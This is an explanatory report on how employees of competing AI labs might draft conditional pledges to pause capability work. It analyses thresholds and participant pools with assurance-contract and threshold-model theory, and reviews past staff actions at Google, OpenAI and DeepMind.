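# Thresholds and Participant Pools in Conditional Pledges by Employees of Rival AI Labs

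## What is a conditional pledge among AI lab employees, and what has to be decided?

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that takes effect only if a stated number or share of other people make the same promise. In the pledges discussed here, the signers would be employees of competing AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI systems. Each signer might promise to stop capability work (work that makes the systems more powerful, as opposed to safer) for some months once enough others had signed. Whoever drafts the pledge has to decide how many signers are enough and whose signatures count.

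### Why stopping alone looks pointless

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Coxon asked whether other lab researchers should keep working because "it's happening anyway". Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Researchers can therefore think the work is very dangerous and still continue it.

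*Do you work at an AI lab?* urges lab staff to quit, but one commenter who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50% advised staying. The commenter argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capability research and would care far less about the risk, and that it was better to still be working at the lab when lots of lab workers press their bosses for a pause. When a strike was suggested in the same exchange, the reply was that the lab would just fire the strikers.

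This reasoning depends on a guess about how easily a lab can replace people, and the guess becomes less accurate as more people leave. A lab with many applicants can fill one vacancy, but it would find it much harder to fill two hundred in the same month, particularly if its rivals were hiring for the same posts. The commenter's argument for staying is therefore an argument against leaving by oneself, and it already includes the idea of many people acting together on the same day.

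The companies face much the same problem. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of several labs, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and each country not to slow down unilaterally. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory term for a situation in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back.

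### The assurance contract

Economists have a device for problems of this kind called an assurance contract, a promise to contribute that binds nobody unless enough people join. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, backers promise money to a project, and the site collects it only if the promises reach the project's target.

Matt Cashman, a researcher with an academic interest in assurance contracts, describes how they can apply to conduct instead of money. The result resembles an open letter whose signatures become public only after the letter has met some safety condition, which replaces the funding target. A conditional pledge by lab staff is an assurance contract in this sense, with a certain number of fellow signers as the condition.

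Under Cashman's version, nobody has to act in a group too small to matter, and nobody's name comes out early. A pledge could offer the first protection without the second. If everyone on a public list promises to stop work once it reaches 500 names, no signer has to walk out alone, but the employer can read the list on the first day. The harm that signing does to a person even if the pledge never takes effect is its exposure cost, which drafters usually reduce by hiding names. How much the first protection reassures signers depends on the threshold the drafters set.

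### The terms of a pledge

Suppose staff at three labs drew up this promise: "I will do no capability work for three months if, by 30 June, at least 150 research staff at each of Labs A, B and C have made this promise."

The action is to do no capability work, and the duration is three months. The pool, meaning the people whose signatures count, is the research staff of the three labs, so a lawyer at Lab A could sign without adding to the count. The threshold, the number or share of signers at which the pledge takes effect, is 150. The words "at each of" add a coverage condition, which requires signers to meet the threshold at several named labs and not only in total. The deadline is 30 June, after which the promise lapses. The trigger is the moment when the participation condition is met and signers are due to act.

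Small changes in wording can determine whether a pledge takes effect. If 400 people sign at Lab A, 300 at Lab B and 149 at Lab C, the pledge has 849 signatures and nobody stops work. If it instead required 450 signatures in total, with no coverage condition, the same 849 people would trigger it. So would 450 people who all worked at Lab A, which may be what Lab A's staff feared.

The pledged action can also vary. A signer might take leave, refuse certain projects or resign. Resigning gives up an employee's bargaining power, whereas refusing a project preserves it for as long as the lab tolerates the refusal. The condition can be an event instead of a number of people. Some writers have suggested that safety-minded staff agree in advance to resign if their company crosses a stated red line, with a third party holding the signatures. The drafters would have to define the red line, which would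 be difficult, and they would still have to decide how many signers they need, since a company can ignore a threat of resignation from six people.

This report covers the pool, the threshold and the coverage condition, which together determine whether a pledge can trigger and which labs lose people when it does. It discusses the action, the duration and the deadline only where they affect those three. Whether lab staff should make such a pledge is a separate question, and the drafting problems are the same whether or not one wants the pledge to succeed.

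### The May 2026 proposal: N people at each of seven labs

The fullest public proposal appeared in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* contains a draft pledge that leaves two numbers, N and K, blank. If at least N employees from each of the frontier labs internationally sign, the signer agrees to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. Walking away can mean taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to the office and refusing to work on anything except safety. The idea came partly from synthetic biology, where researchers had recently agreed to halt their work towards "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

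The author's first list of frontier labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The last two are Chinese, and the author is unsure whether their staff could take part and whether Western staff would sign without them.

Written out, the condition is that the smallest of seven counts reaches N:

min(n₁, n₂, …, n₇) ≥ N

where n₁ is the number of signers at the first lab, and so on. The total plays no part. The author wants a website to post a running tally for each lab with the lab's name hidden, and gives the made-up figures of 27 signers at Org A, 98 at Org B and 125 at Org C. If N were 100, those 250 people would be a long way from a trigger, with one lab over the line. If N were 25, all three labs would be over it, and the question would be what had happened at the other four.

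The tallies would show the public how many researchers are willing to make a personal sacrifice, which the author thinks is a stronger statement than an open letter. They would also warn signers when the trigger was getting close, so that they could make plans. Because the labels are hidden, though, a signer at OpenAI could not be sure whether OpenAI or a rival was delaying the trigger. The labels might not stay secret for long, since the seven labs differ in size and only a few of them could have produced a very large tally.

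Signers would give their real names and prove where they work, and the site would keep the names confidential until the pledge was triggered. The author admits to having no real solution for checking that somebody works at a lab without the lab finding out, and doubts that any way of authenticating a work email address is free of risk. Signers could withdraw, and should if they left the lab they had signed from, so the counts could fall. The draft has no deadline, so the pledge could stay a few names short of its threshold for years while the labs' staff changed.

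The draft is inconsistent about who is in the pool. The author introduces the idea as a pledge by "individual researchers" and expects the tallies to show how many researchers would act, but the pledge itself counts "employees". A recruiter at Anthropic or an accountant at Meta would therefore count towards N, though neither does any work on "AI model advancement" that they could stop. A lab could pass the threshold and lose hardly any research time, which is presumably not what the author intends.

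The author does not say how large N should be. The plan is to first survey lab employees on whether there is any version of the pledge they would publicly sign and, if not, what stands in the way. Starting with a survey is sensible, because a number not tested on the people who would have to sign is only a guess, but it is also slow. The author thinks the survey probably needs approval from an institutional review board, the ethics committee that vets research on human subjects in the United States, and so needs a university or similar body as a partner.

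Besides the choice of N and K, the post ends with other open questions for readers, including whether the condition should take a different form altogether, whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worth having, which barriers to signing are the hardest, and whether some organization could run the pledge. The author could not lead it at the time and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it on.

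The author thinks even a pledge that is never triggered would be useful, because a poor response would undercut the claim that the industry can regulate itself. That seems optimistic, since a low tally could mean that researchers are reluctant to act, are not very worried, or don't trust a website with their names, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

### The earlier comment: 90% of engineers, or $500

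An earlier forum comment had specified a high threshold. Under its proposal, somebody would draw up a list of leading labs and offer their engineers a contract. The signers would all quit if, by the end of 2024, at least 90% of the engineers at every lab on the list had signed. Otherwise each signer would get $500.

The threshold here is a share, so 101 refusals at a lab with 1,000 engineers would make the pledge fail at every lab on the list. The action is harsher than in the May 2026 proposal, since resignation has no end date and there is no K to fill in. The contract needs a deadline because without a date on which it fails, nobody would know when to pay the $500.

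The payment comes from a variant called the dominant assurance contract, which the economist Alex Tabarrok devised. The commenter quoted an example in which ten people would each get $100 of value from a public good that costs $800. The organizer promises to provide the good only if all ten pay $80, and to give a $5 bonus to those who offered to pay if the others fall short. A person who expects the others to refuse should sign to get the bonus. Someone who expects them all to sign should sign too, because paying $80 for something worth $100 is a gain of $20, and refusing would mean getting nothing. The contract is called "dominant" because signing is the better choice whatever the others do.

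The example does not fit engineers at AI labs very well. The second half of its reasoning holds only for people who would rather have everyone quit, themselves included, than carry on as before, and a lab employee may have millions of dollars in unvested stock, far more than the $500 payment. The first half also gives people who don't intend to quit a reason to sign. With a 90% threshold at several companies at once, the pledge would almost certainly fail, so they could sign and wait for the money. Two thousand such signers would cost the organizer $1 million, and the number of signatures would be a poor measure of how many employees were willing to quit.

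The commenter recognized that an assurance contract can help only if most people at the labs already think the world would be better off if all the labs shut down, and have failed to coordinate. The commenter guessed that coordination fails because engineers at each lab consider their employer more responsible than certain rivals: DeepMind's rank theirs above Meta, OpenAI's rank theirs above both, and Anthropic's rank theirs above all three. Each group then feels it would be irresponsible to leave the field to the others. This guess fits what Marks wrote about "less responsible" competitors, and it is the main reason to want a coverage condition. But the commenter also thought Meta's engineers had chosen their employer partly because safety did not worry them, and would never sign. If so, a condition of 90% at each lab could not be met with Meta on the list.

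### What exists so far

Some of the tools for such a pledge already exist. In a funding appeal on the grants site Manifund, Jordan Braunstein describes his Spartacus.app, which collects provisional commitments anonymously and reveals names only when a campaign reaches its goal. His example is an engineer at a large AI company who wants colleagues to speak up about a dangerous feature. In spring 2026 Braunstein reported that the platform was now focused on AI safety and had eight to ten weeks of cash left. He also said that nine organizations, none of them a group of lab employees, had written to say they would try it if it got funding.

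As of 6 December 2026, no conditional pledge by employees of rival AI labs appears to be open for signature. One that opened in the past few weeks, or that staff are sharing privately, could easily have escaped public notice.

Of the statements that AI lab employees have signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the closest to a conditional pledge. At one count in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, and Nolan reports more than 1,300 names. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not promise to stop work themselves, no matter who else signs, so the total is a poor guide to how many of them would sign a pledge that committed them to stopping.

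## How does the threshold change a person's decision to sign?

A higher threshold might make one researcher more willing to sign, because she would stop work alongside 600 colleagues but not alongside 50. It might make another less willing, because she thinks 600 colleagues can manage without her. Economists have mostly studied whether a person's signature is needed, while the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied how many others must act before a person will join them. The two approaches can lead a drafter to choose different thresholds for the same pool.

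### Wasted effort and free riding

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, starts with a river that will flood a plain unless the townspeople build a dike six feet high. A townsman who helps while everyone else stays at home loses 100 and gets flooded anyway. If the others build the dike, he gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. He is better off at home in both cases, because his help is wasted if he works alone and unnecessary if the others build the dike.

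A threshold protects signers from stopping work when too few others do, but people can still gain by not signing. Suppose the mayor announces that work on the dike will begin only if enough people turn up to finish it. Nobody can then lose 100 on half a dike, but if enough others come, the townsman still gets 950 by staying at home and 900 by helping. Similarly, a researcher who wants the labs to slow down can still hope that 600 other people will stop work while she keeps her salary.

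### What a signature is worth

Suppose a person cares only about the result. Let T be the threshold, B her benefit if the action happens, c her loss from taking part, and e her loss from exposure. Let X be the number of other people who will sign, which she does not know.

If she signs, the pledge triggers whenever X is at least T − 1, and she then gets B − c. If she does not sign, it triggers whenever X is at least T, and she gets B for nothing. Her gain from signing is the difference:

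P(X ≥ T−1) · (B − c) − e − P(X ≥ T) · B

The two probabilities differ only by the case in which exactly T − 1 others sign, so the expression simplifies to

**q·B − Q·c − e**

where q is the chance that exactly T − 1 others sign and Q the chance that at least T − 1 do. With exactly T − 1 others she is a pivotal signer, because the pledge would miss its threshold without her. The post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* derives the same expression for contributions of money, with an extra term for refund bonuses.

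The benefit B is multiplied only by q, so her wish for the labs to stop, however strong, gives her a reason to sign only to the extent that her signature might be decisive. The cost c is multiplied by the larger number Q, because she has to stop work whenever the pledge triggers, whether or not her signature was needed. If signing itself has no cost (e = 0), she should sign when q/Q is greater than c/B. The ratio q/Q is the chance that a pledge that triggered with her signature would have failed without it.

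### Why the threshold should be near the number of willing people

Suppose there are n people in the pool and each signs independently with probability p. Raising the threshold from T to T + 1 multiplies the chance of being pivotal by

(n − T)/T × p/(1 − p)

This ratio is greater than 1 when T is below np, the number of people expected to sign, and less than 1 when T is above it. A signature is therefore most likely to be pivotal when the threshold matches the expected number of signers. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) hold the threshold fixed and find that the chance of being pivotal peaks when each of the others signs with probability (T − 1)/(n − 1).

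The peak is very narrow. The table is for a pool of 1,000 in which each of the other 999 people has a 30% chance of signing, so about 300 signatures are likely.

| Threshold | Chance of being pivotal (q) | Chance it triggers if she signs (Q) | B needed if e = 0 | B needed if e is 1% of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 20,000 | over 99.9% | 20,000 × c | 20,000 × c |
| 300 | 1 in 36 | 53% | 19 × c | 20 × c |
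| 350 | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 5 × c | 110 × c |

At 250 the pledge will almost certainly trigger without her, so she has hardly any reason to sign. At 350 it will almost certainly fail, so she will probably never have to stop work. Signing then carries little risk if names stay hidden, but even a small harm from being exposed would outweigh the tiny chance that her name makes the difference. Tabarrok similarly finds that an organizer raising money should set the threshold slightly above the average number of contributors expected.

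Real signers would be much less sure of the numbers than this. If a researcher thought every total from 0 to 999 equally likely, her chance of being pivotal would be 1 in 1,000 at any threshold, and at a threshold of 300 she would need B to be 701 times c for signing to be worthwhile. The chance also depends on the size of the pool. When half the pool has to sign and each person is as likely as not to do so, the scaling-laws post puts the chance of landing exactly on the threshold at 0.08 for 100 people and 0.04 for 400, which is roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the pool size.

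Adding people to the pool can make success less likely. Nöldeke and Peña show that when identical people all sign with the same probability, the chance of reaching a fixed threshold falls as the group grows, because each person relies more on the others. The result also holds for refundable contributions, such as signatures on a conditional pledge, if the cost is low enough, which for a threshold of 150 means below about 3% of the benefit. Lab staff are not identical, so this is not a forecast for an actual pledge.

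These requirements seem almost impossible to meet if B is only what the signer herself gains from a pause. But a person who cares only about the result can still count its value to other people. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone, and that a three-month pause would make this even slightly less likely, could value the pause at thousands of times her salary for those months and so have little temptation to free ride.

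### Unanimity

Tabarrok's mayor can instead build the dike only if everyone in town agrees to help. A townsman who stays at home then gets nothing, because there is no dike, while agreeing gets him 900. In the formula, a threshold equal to the whole pool makes q and Q equal, so the gain from signing becomes q·(B − c) − e. Nobody can free ride, because the pledge cannot trigger without every signature.

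The drawback of requiring everyone to sign is that one refusal stops the pledge from taking effect. If each of 1,000 people is independently 99% likely to sign, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9% each, it is still 37%. Someone who supports the pledge could block it just by being on holiday. The forum comment's threshold of 90% at every lab has a milder form of this drawback.

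### Pledges that nobody signs

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal (1984) worked out the equilibria for groups in which each person chooses whether to make a fixed contribution, and the group gets what it wants if enough people contribute. If contributors lose their contribution when too few people contribute, there are two kinds of equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. Either nobody contributes, or exactly the required number do. Palfrey and Rosenthal also found that refunds keep all of these equilibria and can add more.

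If ten people have signed a pledge that needs 200 and signing has no downside, none of the ten gains by withdrawing and nobody else gains by joining, so the pledge can stay at ten names indefinitely. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria in a unanimity contract among 25 people to build a dike, and the dike gets built in only one of them. If signing exposes signers to even a small harm, the ten would rather withdraw, and the only remaining equilibria are those in which exactly T people (the threshold) sign or nobody does.

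*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) gives some reason for optimism. In one example, a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours, who get their money back if their offers fall short. Neither would pay for the light alone, so if each offers nothing, neither has a reason to change. But neither would sensibly offer as much as 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can never buy the light, while a larger one might. If both neighbours see this, they each offer more than 0.4 and the light goes up. Bagnoli and Lipman prove more generally that once people discard choices that can never do better than some alternative, only efficient outcomes survive.

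The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. It also assumes that people lose nothing when an offer fails. If a researcher does lose something, e, by signing a pledge that fails, she is better off not signing when she expects nobody else to. If her colleagues reason the same way, nobody signs and their expectations turn out to be correct. Hiding names therefore makes signers more comfortable and also reduces this reason not to sign. If e is zero, a pledge with few names can still recover, but even a small e gives people a reason to leave it. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) found in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* that groups in laboratory games also often fail to coordinate on an imposed threshold.

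### Personal minimums

In the payoff formula, the cost of acting is the same whether 50 people act or 600. That is hard to believe for someone thinking of stopping work at an AI lab, since a lab can dismiss 50 people far more easily than 600. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes each person by how many others must have already joined before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. Granovetter calls this number the person's threshold, but here it is called a personal minimum to distinguish it from the threshold of a pledge. In one of his examples, a strike, he expects teachers without tenure to want more people to have joined before them than teachers with tenure would.

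His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to a person who waits for 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second riot as the work of a lone troublemaker, though the two crowds differ by only one person.

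A conditional pledge could get past that gap. Three people in the altered crowd would act in a group of three, namely the one who would act alone and the two who would each act if two others did. If they signed a pledge with a threshold of three, they would start together, and the other 97 would follow one after another. The pledge works without anyone willing to go second, as long as enough people would act in a group the size of its threshold.

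### The F(T) test

Each person's minimum includes themselves, so someone with a personal minimum of 200 will act in any group of 200 or more. F(T) is the number of people in the pool whose minimum is T or less. These are the people who would sign a pledge with a threshold of T, so the pledge can trigger only if F(T) is at least T. Here is a made-up pool of 1,000 employees.

| Threshold T | Willing to act in a group of T, F(T) | Surplus or shortfall | Outcome |
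|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | −20 | fails |
| 200 | 220 | +20 | triggers |
| 400 | 380 | −20 | fails |
| 600 | 650 | +50 | triggers |

In this model, raising the threshold never loses a signer, because anyone who would act with 200 people would also act with 400. But the pledge triggers only if enough people sign to meet the higher threshold. Raising it from 200 to 400 adds 160 signers but requires 200 more, and the pledge no longer triggers. Raising it from 400 to 600 adds 270, perhaps because many employees feel safe only as part of a majority, and the pledge triggers again.

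A drafter whose pledge had just failed at a threshold of 400 would probably lower it for the next attempt. In this pool, a threshold of 200 would succeed, and 220 people would stop work. Others might join once they saw the 220 stop, but the total could never pass 380, because only 380 people would act even in a group of 400. If the drafter had raised the threshold instead, 650 of the same employees could have stopped work.

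F(T) is hard to guess from general impressions of how staff feel. Granovetter modelled crowds of 100 people whose minimums were normally distributed around an average of 25, and varied only the spread. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is just above. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with moving the study of collective behaviour from the average level of interest to its distribution. A survey finding that the typical lab employee wants a quarter of the staff to sign with them would therefore not settle whether a pledge with a threshold of a quarter could trigger.

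A person's minimum also depends on the situation. The same person may want 50 others to join her for a week's leave and 500 for a resignation, so changing the pledged action changes F(T). It can also matter who the others are. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined, and who counts each friend twice. If 48 of 100 people are rioting and none of the 100 are her friends, she stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends and 15 of those have joined, she perceives the proportion as 63 out of 120 and joins. A researcher might likewise care more about ten people on her own team than about 200 at a rival lab.

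The test also assumes that a bigger group never makes anyone less willing to join. Granovetter notes that some cautious people might join a riot at 50% and leave at 90%, fearing that one so large would bring official reprisals. The same could happen among lab staff if some wanted a stoppage large enough to get the managers' attention but small enough not to hand the lead to a lab outside the pledge. The number willing could then fall as T rose, and the drafter would have to ask people about each threshold separately.

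### When more signers are expected

Suppose a researcher learns that 650 colleagues will sign a pledge that needs 200. According to the payoff formula, she should not sign, because q is practically zero and her signature is therefore worthless. In Granovetter's model, if her personal minimum is 200, she signs because having that many other signers makes her safer. The payoff model therefore settles at exactly T signers, while a pledge between people with personal minimums can go well past its threshold.

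The commenter who expected a lab to simply fire its strikers was worried about acting in small numbers, which is the worry a personal minimum describes. Coxon's question of why anyone should stop when "it's happening anyway" is closer to the formula, since he was asking whether one person's choice changes anything. Someone with both worries would sign only if she thought the group was large enough to be safe and still needed her.

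The design of the pledge affects which worry is stronger. In the payoff model, everyone decides at once without seeing the others' choices, as they would if the count were secret. In Granovetter's crowd, people can see who has already acted. The running tallies in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would put signers in a similar position, though nobody in the tally has yet stopped work. A rising tally would reassure people who didn't want to act alone but, once it was well past the threshold, would lead others to think their signatures weren't needed.

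Granovetter's model is simpler partly because it leaves out how much anyone gains from the outcome. He cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to break the law but went along because they would have lost status by refusing. A pledge could reach its threshold in the same way, even if some signers would have preferred that it didn't.

### Paying people to sign

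The dominant assurance contract, with its bonus for signers if the contract fails, is Tabarrok's answer to the pledge that nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to. Call the bonus b. The gain from signing becomes

q·B − Q·c + (1 − Q)·b − e

Suppose first that the pledge takes effect only if everyone in the pool signs. Signing is then worth B − c − e to an employee if all the others sign, and b − e if anyone refuses. As in the $80 example, everyone should sign, whatever they expect the others to do, as long as the benefit exceeds the costs of acting and signing together and the bonus exceeds the cost of signing. In theory, then, everyone signs and the organizer never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which prevents the bank run that would have led them to claim the money.

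When the threshold is less than the whole pool, the argument for signing is weaker. If enough others have signed to meet it, a person does better by staying out and enjoying the result. In equilibrium, exactly the required number sign, so the contract still succeeds.

Tabarrok has since tested the idea with the economists Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he reports that refund bonuses work in laboratory experiments. The three also found, in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, that a bonus reserved for early contributors is very effective at getting early commitments. Such a bonus could help a pledge that might otherwise have almost no names in its first weeks. Both results concern money for projects, though, where contributors know they can lose no more than they contribute.

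When people would lose more by acting than they would gain from the result, the equilibrium in Tabarrok's model has one signer fewer than the threshold. People sign for the bonus until one more signature would oblige them all to act. With a threshold of 600 and a bonus of $500, the organizer would pay 599 people a total of $299,500, and no lab would lose a day's work. A commenter on *what if ai safety employees unionised* struggled to imagine a large fraction of lab employees giving up unvested stock options. If the commenter is right and the pledged action forfeits that stock, this result is likely among employees who consider only their own gains and losses.

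A larger bonus does not solve the problem. The organizer pays it only if the pledge fails, so it can make up for e but not for c. Even making up for e could be expensive. If signers see a 5% chance that their employer finds out, and expect that to cost them $1 million, each bonus has to exceed $50,000, or about $30 million in total for 599 people. The organizer also cannot collect a resignation the way Kickstarter collects a payment, so a signer who had counted on failure might not act when the pledge triggered.

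Only money paid once the pledge takes effect, like a union's strike pay, would reduce c. Replacing three months of salary for 600 signers, at $100,000 each, would cost $60 million and would not protect their stock if the lab dismissed them.

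## What have staff actions at AI companies achieved, and with how many people?

The formulas for signing a pledge assume that reaching the threshold gets signers what they want, but they do not show whether 50 people or 5,000 could change what an AI company does. The best evidence on that comes from the outcomes of past staff actions.

Staff can stop the work if enough of the people who know how to do it stay away. They can bargain by convincing managers that refusing their demands would hurt the company more than agreeing to them. They can also alarm the public, so that customers, voters and politicians press the company. These methods overlap, since staff often bargain by threatening to stop work, and walkouts make the news. But the number of people needed may differ greatly between them.

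### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was using AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. Andrias (2026), in *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too*, recalls that staff also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss how to protest.

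Alphabet, Google's parent company, then employed about 85,000 people, so nearly 5% of them signed. The letter became public in April. At the start of June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with those principles.

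Most signers risked little more than annoying their managers, at a company that was hiring thousands of people a year. Google also gave up little at first. Executives told staff that the Maven contract was worth about $9 million, when Alphabet's annual revenue was over $100 billion, though leaked emails showed that some managers hoped the contract would grow far larger. A company can drop one small contract much more easily than it can stop improving its main product, which is roughly what a conditional pledge by AI researchers would require.

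The win lasted less than seven years. Google later took a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, as The Next Web reported, and in February 2025 it removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its principles. By then it had also made protest harder. In an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest.

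Some of the effect lasted longer than the principles. Press reports in March 2026 described Pentagon officials who were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out once before.

### Google staff try again in 2026

By then the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, including on classified networks. Anthropic refused, because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance in the United States and automated warfare. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using the company's products.

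In February, about 250 Google staff signed a private petition asking the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to stop any deal without such limits. On 27 April a larger group wrote to Pichai asking him to turn down classified work entirely, arguing that Google would have no way to see what the military did with its models. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the group at more than 600 people, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents.

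Google signed anyway, and on 1 May the Department of War named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The agreement includes a sentence saying that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that nothing in it obliges the Pentagon to comply. In a memo, management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

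A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter eventually gathered about 1,000 names. Alphabet now has roughly 190,000 employees, so that is about half of one percent, a tenth of the share that signed in 2018. It would be easy to conclude that 5% is enough and 0.5% is not, but a lot else had changed:

- The 2018 protesters had about two months between their letter becoming public and Google's concession, while the 2026 signers wrote when the deal was nearly finished.
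- In 2018 Google could drop the contract without much fear of punishment. In 2026 it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and several rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms.
- Layoffs across the industry had made tech workers easier to replace, or at least more afraid that they were.
- Some staff had never heard of the letter, because Google had not told them about the negotiations.

Any of these could explain the different result, and 4,000 signatures might have failed in 2026 as well.

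OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon deal earlier in the year, and critics got a little further there. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott makes it hard to tell how much of this the staff achieved.

### Resignations and a union at DeepMind

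Several people left Google over the agreement. A director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*), as did Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who had organized the petition to Dean. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. The agreement is still in force.

Liguori did win something else by publishing her employment contract, which bars DeepMind researchers from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend that clause for existing staff. Steinhorn writes for a publisher on the workers' side of the dispute, and the company has not yet changed anything. Still, one person got a concession from management, because the bad publicity hurt the company more than the clause helped it.

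Her former colleagues are seeking a legal right to bargain collectively. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to order a ballot at DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, and Steinhorn at 1,200. The unions win if more people vote yes than no. If half of 1,200 people voted, just over 300 yes votes would oblige the company to negotiate with a union representing all 1,200.

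DeepMind staff want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately. DeepMind's legal position is that staff may negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which contracts the company accepts. If the company is right, a majority vote would not give them a say over the issue that led many of them to organize.

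### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered him a job running a new AI lab. By that morning, about 500 OpenAI employees had signed a letter to the board. They said they might resign and join him, and would do so imminently unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had quit in protest. More than 700 of the roughly 770 staff had signed soon afterwards. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

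This is the clearest win that staff at an AI company have had. Almost everyone at the company supported it, and they had very little to lose. Microsoft had told them that it had jobs for all of them, and one of its executives publicly promised to match their pay. Staying put was arguably riskier, since employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would be worth much less, if it happened at all, if the staff left.

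In the payoff formula, the cost of taking part (c) was close to zero and perhaps negative, so hardly anyone gained by leaving the action to others. The exposure cost had also shifted to the people who hadn't signed, because they stood out once 700 of the 770 had. A public count that climbs by the hour resembles the crowd in Granovetter's model.

Nobody can say whether the staff needed 700 signatures, and perhaps 400 would have been enough. Over the weekend, the board had already begun talking to Altman about returning, and investors were pushing for it. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, signed the letter.

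The larger difficulty in using this case is that the staff and the company's biggest investor wanted the same thing, which was for the company to carry on as before under the same boss. People who pledged to stop capability work would be opposing both their managers and their investors. A rival seems very unlikely to offer 700 researchers matching pay to stop building AI for three months.

### One resignation that reached 100 million people

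Jacob Coxon, acting alone, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported 159 million views two days later, a figure that includes repeat views.

Coxon risked more than the signers of the letters did. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay six before any of their shares vest. He therefore left with no Anthropic shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He invited other lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or to "call for different conditions".

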